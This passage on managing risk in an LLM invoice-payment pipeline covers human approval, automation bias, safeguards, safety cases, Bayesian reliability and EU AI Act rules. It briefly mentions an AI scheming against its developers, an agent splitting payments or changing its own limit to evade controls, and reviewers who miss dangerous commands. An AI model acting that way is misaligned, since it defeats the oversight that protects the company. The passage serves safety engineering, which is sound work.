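The $10,000 rule sends large payments to a person, so its value depends on how carefully people review them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real request. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, with a rate of about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

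Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so people with more at stake might do better. Low stakes don't explain the decline during sessions, though, because the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end. If the invoice company's reviewers caught 13.6% of the F2 payments that got past its other checks, they would prevent only about $20,000 of the $150,000 loss.

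People miss some problems because a request for approval often shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

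Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
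| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. Reviewers found the two most informative screens much more demanding than the short description. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, which left little time to become tired or careless.

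The invoice company's approval screen could show the invoice, the order and any hold, with a sentence such as "This pays $6,000 more than the order." If 600 payments a month exceed $10,000, reviewing them at 33 seconds each would take about five and a half hours. Reviewing all 10,000 payments would take 92 hours, and reviewers would probably pay less attention to each one. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited supply that every referral reduces, although its results come from modelling, not from a study of people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before a visible failure reveals the problem.

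Reviewers may also trust the system too much, a tendency called automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made their own estimates from tissue samples before they saw an AI system's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement and followed wrong advice. This happened equally often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. The 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher.

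The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. The company should therefore make rejecting a payment as easy as approving it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that people agree with a system more often when they see its answer before forming their own. The clerk could therefore enter the amount from the invoice before seeing the reader's figure. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people lose the skills they need for review when they stop doing the work themselves. They recommend rotating reviewers and keeping those skills in use, which here could mean processing some invoices by hand.

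### A catalogue of strategies

Other fields have used many of these safeguards for decades. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, collected more than 110 strategies after noticing that counter-terrorism specialists and electrical engineers used similar ones. Each strategy had to have uses in at least two fields, and most do not require precise estimates of probability. Gutfraind and Bier adapted the catalogue to systems built on language models and sorted it into five categories, which could apply to the invoice pipeline as follows:

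| Category | Purpose | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Prepare the system for events nobody predicted | The payment tool refuses to pay when it can't check for a hold |
| Reactive | Detect an event early and contain it | Software stops payments if many suppliers suddenly change bank accounts |
| Formal | Use set procedures to find and reduce risks | An experienced clerk supervises each new model before it works alone |
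| Against adversaries | Allow for an opponent who adapts | The company varies which invoices get an extra check |
| Multi-stage | Take early steps that improve later choices | The company adds suppliers a few at a time |

Gutfraind and Bier suggest narrowing the list of strategies by considering how much harm the system could do, what resources are available and whether anyone might attack it. Simple structural measures are usually enough for a low-value system, while an important one also justifies detection and formal analysis. A language model can match strategies to the parts of a system, but they found that its suggestions were usually infeasible or too complex, though some contained interesting ideas.

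They also describe an earlier trial by Shi and Gutfraind (*Sustainability-focused Generative AI Risk Mitigation Strategies*, 2025), which aimed to reduce hallucinations in a system that retrieves documents before answering questions. Of the strategies in the catalogue, 15% seemed highly promising and were new to the project, which had already considered or adopted another 31%.

This shows that the catalogue can help a project team find ideas it has overlooked. It is weak evidence that the ideas work, because the percentages reflect opinions about one project and Gutfraind and Bier do not report a measured fall in hallucinations. They also caution that overlapping safety systems can introduce new failures, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

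### Rating a safeguard

Gutfraind suggests choosing safeguards with a grid that has risks as rows and safeguards as columns. The analyst marks which risks each safeguard controls, and the company can then look for the smallest set of safeguards that covers every risk. A simple mark does not distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, so it is better to rate each safeguard on coverage, independence and evidence of effect.

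Coverage is the share of failures, or of losses, that the safeguard could act on. Independence is how well it keeps working when the agents it guards against go wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish structural independence, where an agent cannot alter the check on its work, from statistical independence, where the agent's errors and the check's errors are unrelated. A checker that the matcher cannot edit may still misread the same invoices that the matcher misreads. Evidence of effect ranges from a plausible argument to tests on other systems to tests on the company's own pipeline.

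| Safeguard | Coverage | Independence | Evidence before the company tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt telling the matcher to look for holds | F2, but not late holds | Low, because the same model must follow it | Similar prompts reduced violations elsewhere, by very different amounts |
| Database of holds | F2 and late holds | High from the models, but dependent on staff entries | Sentinel worked well with complete records |
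| Human approval above $10,000 | Any wrong payment above that sum | Moderate, and lower if the reviewer relies on the matcher's note | Reviewers missed many unsafe requests in experiments |
| Daily budget in the payment tool | Total overpayment, but not missed payments | High, if no agent can change it | The design is sound, but the code may not enforce it |
| Vote among five readers | F1 when the error varies between runs | Low for errors caused by the scan itself | Voting gave small gains or none in measured tests |

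A safeguard should not improve any score on the FMEA worksheet until the company has tested it, because a check can look sound and still fail. In code that had already passed review, Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks that would accept work even if the thing they were meant to examine was missing. The repaired checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, mainly because the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to guide the repairs. When they tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks, 23.3% got through.

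The company's worksheet gives F2 a detection rating of 6, and the team expects the new database to lower it to 2. On the company's scale, a 2 means the checks miss no more than 20% of failures. If the company places 14 test holds and the payment tool blocks all 14 payments, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 20%.

Purchasing staff should enter the test holds, because a programmer who inserts perfect records would test only the lookup. Someone who didn't build the database should choose the cases, which could include two invoices with similar numbers, a hold placed an hour before payment and an offline database. The worksheet also needs a new row for holds entered wrongly. Its occurrence rating will be a guess until the company has counted these errors.

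## How can residual risk be argued to be acceptable?

Some risk remains after a company has put its safeguards in place. To argue that this residual risk is acceptable, the company can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the usual structure Touzet and colleagues describe, the writer makes a claim about safety, divides it into smaller claims, explains why those support the larger one, and gives evidence for each. The writer also looks for defeaters, or conditions under which the argument would fail.

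*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case, which assesses one system, from a safety framework, which sets a developer's general policy on risk. Writing out the argument in a safety case makes its weak points easier to find. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that a safety case cover the whole system in its context. For the invoice pipeline, that would include the mailbox, the reviewers and the bank as well as the four agents.

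### A short case for F2

Suppose the company wants to accept the risk of F2, in which the matcher loses an instruction to withhold payment. The only new safeguard is the payment tool's $10,000 limit on payments that no person has approved. The company claims that F2 will cost it no more than $50,000 in an average month through these unattended payments. The claim rests on four smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
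|---|---|---|
| No unattended payment exceeds $10,000 | The payment tool refused test requests for $10,001 | An agent splits a larger payment into several small ones |
| F2 occurs only when the supplier has a long email history | Models overlook more when their input is long | F2 also occurs with short histories |
| F2 affects at most 1% of long-history invoices | 300 trials without a failure, which give 95% confidence | Reviewers missed a failure, or the trials were unlike real work |
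| There are 500 long-history invoices a month | The company's records | The number grows |

The argument connects them by multiplying: 500 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50,000. The limit keeps the case short because the company doesn't need to know why the matcher loses instructions or how large the disputed bills are.

The 95% confidence applies only to the third claim. If the company were 95% sure of each claim and the doubts were independent, it would be about 81% sure of all four. Touzet and colleagues point out that high confidence in a main claim requires extremely high confidence in every smaller claim, and that simple ways of combining confidence levels often assume independence. If the company is only 60% sure that F2 is confined to long histories, this argument can't justify more than 60% confidence in its conclusion.

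### What could defeat it

The belief about long histories is the weakest part of the case, because the 300 trials provide no evidence about the other 9,500 invoices. If the matcher failed on 0.2% of those, the 19 extra failures a month would raise the possible loss from $50,000 to $240,000.

A critic should also ask how many of the 300 invoices came with an instruction that the matcher could lose. If only 15 did, the trial tested the matcher on this task only 15 times, and it could still lose up to 18% of instructions. The bound of 5 a month would then depend largely on instructions being rare. If a bad batch of goods led purchasing staff to place 100 holds in one month, the matcher could lose up to 18 of them, at a cost of up to $180,000.

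Thirty trials without a failure, on invoices that come with an instruction and from every kind of supplier, would fix both faults. They would give the same bound of 5 failures a month, and so the same $50,000, without requiring any assumption about email histories. The bound is about 10% of instructions, so the company could also calculate how much the $50,000 would rise in a month with more disputes.

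The claim should state two other limits. The $50,000 is an average, and if the true rate were five failures a month, more than five would occur in about 38% of months. The claim also leaves out payments above $10,000 that a person wrongly approves, and late holds, which arrive after the matcher has finished. If five lost instructions all concerned $50,000 bills and reviewers caught half of them, the company would lose $125,000 without contradicting its claim.

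### Three tests of acceptability

A sound argument for $50,000 still doesn't establish that $50,000 is acceptable. The company can apply three common tests, which may give different answers.

| Test | What the company asks | Result for F2 with only the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Is the loss below a maximum set in advance? | Passes if the maximum is $60,000 a month |
| Comparison | Is the pipeline at least as safe as the process it replaced? | Passes if clerks lost $70,000 a month in the same way |
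| As low as reasonably practicable | Would every further safeguard cost far more than the risk it removes? | Fails if a $5,000 database of holds would prevent $40,000 of losses |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes arguments of the first two kinds. A threshold-based argument connects an estimate of residual risk directly to the main claim, so it's only as good as the estimate. A comparative argument has to show that the system is no worse than the old process across defined aspects of safety. The company can't make that argument if nobody counted the clerks' mistakes. Even with a count, an average can hide differences in how errors are distributed, because clerks may overlook scattered holds while the pipeline loses every hold from one supplier at once. The test is also easy to pass if the old process was poor.

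"As low as reasonably practicable" is a test from British safety law. The person responsible must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so a company can't stop just because the risk has fallen below a threshold. The invoice company would struggle to justify relying on the limit alone, because it knows of a cheap database that would also catch late holds.

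*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also describes a guideline-based argument, in which a system is acceptable because it follows a recognised framework. This argument depends on the premise that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. Hardly anyone could yet support that premise for pipelines built on language models.

### Who accepts the risk and who bears it

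A named person with authority over the pipeline has to accept the risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses four responsibilities that providers of general-purpose AI models should allocate under the EU's code: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This division is also useful for a company that pays invoices, although the code isn't meant for one. The board could oversee the risk, the finance manager could own it, an analyst could track the losses, and internal auditors could check the safety case. Under the code, providers should also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power.

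The person who accepts a risk often doesn't bear it. If the company pays a bill it meant to dispute, its owners lose money. If a safeguard delays a valid payment, a small supplier may be unable to pay its staff, although nobody asked the supplier to accept that risk. The finance manager may also have a target for fast processing while the losses come out of the purchasing department's budget. A safety case should therefore state the losses for each group separately.

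The risk owner also needs to understand the argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent safety case that nobody really understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also record what they don't understand. For F2, an auditor could ask the finance manager what would happen to the $50,000 if short histories also caused failures. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but haven't yet tried them on anyone, so we don't know how well the tests reveal a lack of understanding.

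### Arguing from the size of the loss

The company could also leave out the trials and argue from the payment limit alone. About 50 invoices a month come with an instruction to withhold payment, so F2 can happen at most about 50 times a month. With the $10,000 limit, unattended losses can't exceed about $500,000 a month, even if the matcher loses every instruction.

This argument needs a correct count of instructions and a limit that agents can't evade. Its weakness is that the maximum loss it gives may be too large to accept. The company's figure of $50,000 is a tenth of the $500,000 maximum only because of the trials and the belief about long histories. If the company could survive losing $500,000, it might run the pipeline while it collects better evidence. Otherwise, it should lower the limit first.

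### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines a belief held before testing, called a prior, with the test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the standard calculation. The assessor takes the probability that the failure rate is within the bound and all the tests succeed, then divides it by the overall probability that all the tests succeed.

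Few assessors could justify a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. The next step, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, is to find the most pessimistic prior that still fits the partial belief.

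Suppose the company has confidence θ, before testing, that F2's rate on long-history invoices is at most ε. It then runs *n* clean trials and wants to know how confident it can be that the rate is at most *b*, a looser bound than ε. The worst-case answer is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

The most pessimistic prior puts all the favourable belief at ε, the highest rate that the company's belief allows there. It puts the remaining belief just above *b*, where the rate is unacceptable but clean trials are least able to rule it out. With ε = 0.1%, *b* = 1% and 300 clean trials, the results are:

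| Belief before testing | Confidence afterwards that the rate is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% confident of a rate of at most 0.1%, worst case otherwise | 63% |
| 50% confident, worst case otherwise | 94% |
| 90% confident, worst case otherwise | 99% |
| Every rate equally likely (a uniform prior) | 95% |
| Rates near 0 and 1 favoured (the Jeffreys prior) | 99% |

The last two are standard choices for an assessor who claims to know nothing. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that these choices can be dangerously optimistic when tests produce few or no failures, because they add unjustified assumptions. In the table, for example, an assessor who doubts the matcher can justify only 63% confidence, while the Jeffreys prior gives 99% from the same trials.

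The method also shows when testing can't help. If the company believes only that the rate has a 50% chance of being at most 1%, the worst-case confidence in a bound of 1% stays at 50% after any number of clean trials, because the true rate might be just below 1% or just above it, and no test could tell these apart.

Whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim being assessed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case chance that the next *m* cases will all succeed. With the 50% belief and 300 clean trials, the worst-case chance that next month's 500 long-history invoices will all escape F2 is about 47%. The most pessimistic prior for this question puts the other 50% of the probability at a failure rate of about 0.35%, not 1%. A rate of 1% would probably have caused a failure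 in the trials, whereas a rate of 0.35% could easily have caused none and would still cause one or two failures a month.

For the invoice pipeline, even the partial belief is hard to justify. Salako and Muhammad list possible grounds, such as successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. But the company can't analyse a language model as it would ordinary code, and results from an earlier model may not carry over. Salako and Muhammad also report that small departures from independence can greatly change the result, and 300 invoices from 20 suppliers are unlikely to be independent. The calculation covers short histories only if the company includes them in its trials.

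### Margins and stopping rules

If the company applies a safety factor of three, it must be able to accept $150,000 a month instead of $50,000. The short-history failures in the earlier example would raise the $50,000 to $240,000, so the factor would need to be at least 4.8. The company could not have known from the 300 trials to choose 5 instead of 3. A margin is sensible for known differences between tests and real work, but it protects poorly against a false belief about the cause of failures.

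Staged release can expose such a belief if the company decides in advance what will make it stop. Suppose it starts with a representative sample of 2,000 invoices a month and stops automated payment at the second F2 failure. If the true rate is 24 failures per 10,000 invoices, as in the short-history example, this rule has about a 95% chance of stopping the pipeline in the first month. If the rate is the claimed 5 per 10,000, the rule still has a 26% chance of stopping it needlessly that month. The first stage would include about ten instructions, so unattended losses from F2 would be at most about $100,000.

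These figures hold only if somebody notices every failure. If staff notice only half, the chance of stopping the worse pipeline in the first month falls from 95% to 69%. The company should therefore check every instruction in the first stage to see whether the payment went out, instead of waiting for complaints.

A stop also can't undo payments already sent. Barrett and colleagues considered similar problems for a coding agent, including the delay between detection and response and the code already in shipped products. The invoice company should count the payments that could go out before anyone acts and include them in the loss it agrees to accept.

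### Why a clean record or a low score is not enough

The simplest argument for accepting a risk is that nobody has seen the failure. This argument's strength depends on how many chances the failure had to occur, whether someone would have noticed it, and whether the tests included the conditions that matter. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone can't provide systematic assurance for safety-critical LLM agents, because nobody can list all their possible failures at the design stage. This is a strong reason to combine tests with limits on harm, but not a reason to ignore tests when the claim is as narrow as the one about F2.

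A low risk priority number (RPN) doesn't show that a risk is acceptable either. Suppose the team lowers F2's severity rating from 10 to 5 because of the $10,000 limit. With occurrence still at 2 and detection at 6, the RPN falls from 120 to 60, well below the thresholds of 100 and 125 that some teams use. On the company's scales, the occurrence and detection ratings correspond to 1 to 20 failures a month, of which the checks miss 21% to 60%. At $10,000 per missed failure, the monthly loss could be from about $2,000 to $120,000. If the company can tolerate $60,000, it can't tell from the RPN whether F2 is acceptable. The losses from thirty failure modes, each with an RPN of 60, could also add up to a total that no single row of the worksheet shows.

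### Published safety cases and their critics

Most published safety cases for language models concern harms far greater than a wrong payment. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model can't give attackers significant help. The template divides this claim into scenarios with particular attackers, methods and targets. Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developers' intentions. Barrett and colleagues treated that case as a possible component of a larger safety case for a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code.

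They found that customers would benefit from component safety cases for general-purpose models, but that developers don't currently supply them. The invoice company has the same problem. It can test the matcher, but it can't get an argument from the model's developer about when the model ignores text in its context window.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend listing the simplifications in a case and asking whether each is "true enough" for the decision. Treating the 300 trials as independent may be true enough if they cover many suppliers, but assuming that F2 never happens with short histories isn't, because a small error in that assumption could almost quintuple the loss.

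Critics disagree about whether developers can make safety cases work for the most advanced systems. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* gives leading companies a less than 20% chance of succeeding if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts. The UK government's AI Security Institute accepts that researchers disagree widely about the risks and about how well safety methods work, and regards this as a reason to sketch cases now so that others can criticise and improve them. The pessimistic estimate is a personal judgement about extreme risks under competitive pressure, so it doesn't rule out a company arguing that its invoice losses will stay below a limit.

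Touzet and colleagues also criticize the method itself, arguing that a safety case can't replace risk scenarios, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm. The writer of a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed to argue credibly that a system is safe, while someone writing risk scenarios tries to map the ways it could cause harm. Safety cases also often replace an untestable claim with a related testable one, which may not describe how the failure would really happen.

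They also cite Leveson's warning that a convincing argument can hide failures nobody has examined, and that people who set out to prove safety tend to overlook contrary evidence. Leveson suggests trying instead to show that the system is unsafe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI researchers have understood safety cases, and uses established safety engineering to build an example around two hazardous events.

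The F2 case supports the argument about risk scenarios. Every step could be correct and the company could still lose money on late holds, which the case leaves out. A scenario that followed a hold from the warehouse to the bank would reveal the gap. Touzet and colleagues would still use safety cases, but they want the results of risk modelling to serve as evidence in them, for example to support a claim that the company has identified the main hazards.

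### What the law and standards require

The EU's AI Act has rules on residual risk for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined beforehand.

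Article 9 doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the original proposal unworkable and supported amendments that would let providers weigh costs and benefits. The final text refers to technical feasibility and to risks that providers can reasonably reduce, but not to cost. A provider therefore has to choose and defend a test of acceptability.

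These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

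The invoice pipeline probably falls outside these rules. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and some credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, but not paying suppliers. If the company used a similar pipeline to rank job applicants, Article 9 would apply to it.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to set its criteria for acceptable risk in a plan, including criteria for cases where nobody can estimate the probability of harm. In those cases, the manufacturer must list the possible consequences and use the list to evaluate and control the risk. If a residual risk fails the criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may accept it only if the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer must also evaluate the overall residual risk,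 tell users about significant residual risks, and review its conclusions as information arrives from real use.

The invoice company could apply the rule about unknown probabilities to failures whose rate it can't estimate, such as an agent changing its own payment limit. For each one, it would record the worst plausible loss and decide in advance how large a loss it could accept without knowing the probability.

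### What reopens the case

A safety case applies to the system the company tested. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat its formal assessment, called a conformity assessment, after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of software architecture or intended purpose as examples. It exempts changes that occur as a system continues to learn in use, if the provider planned and assessed them beforehand.

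It isn't always clear which changes count. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, considers a supplier that replaces the model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version, which significantly changes its accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such updates. CERRE suggests looking at changes in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation. Applied to F2, these would include:

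| Change | Part of the F2 case that needs new evidence |
|---|---|
| A new model version behind the matcher | The 300 trials, which tested the old version |
| A new way of retrieving or summarising emails | The trials and the belief about long histories |
| An increase in the payment limit to $20,000 | The loss per failure, which doubles the total to $100,000 |
| An increase in long-history invoices from 500 to 800 a month | The number exposed, which raises the total to $80,000 |
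| A new rule that lets an agent approve payments above the limit | The meaning of "unattended" |
| An F2 failure on a short-history invoice | The belief that F2 needs a long history |
| One F2 failure in a repeat of the 300 trials | The failure rate, whose bound rises to about 8 a month, or $79,000 |

A change in one part can also invalidate the evidence about another part. In an example from CERRE, a hospital's first AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a later one uses the score to decide when to raise an alarm. An update makes the first system more accurate but shifts its scores, so the alarm system may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, the invoice company's matcher might retrieve the wrong email history if a new reader recorded suppliers' names in a different format.

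The company doesn't have to repeat every trial after each change. CERRE notes that EU product guidance doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests of anything a modification doesn't affect. The invoice company could raise its payment limit without repeating the trials of the matcher, because only the loss per failure changes. With a new language model, it's much harder to know what stayed the same, so the company should repeat all the trials that involve the model. It should also ask the supplier to keep the tested version available during those trials. If the model changed without notice, the company would be relying on a safety argument for a system it no longer runs.
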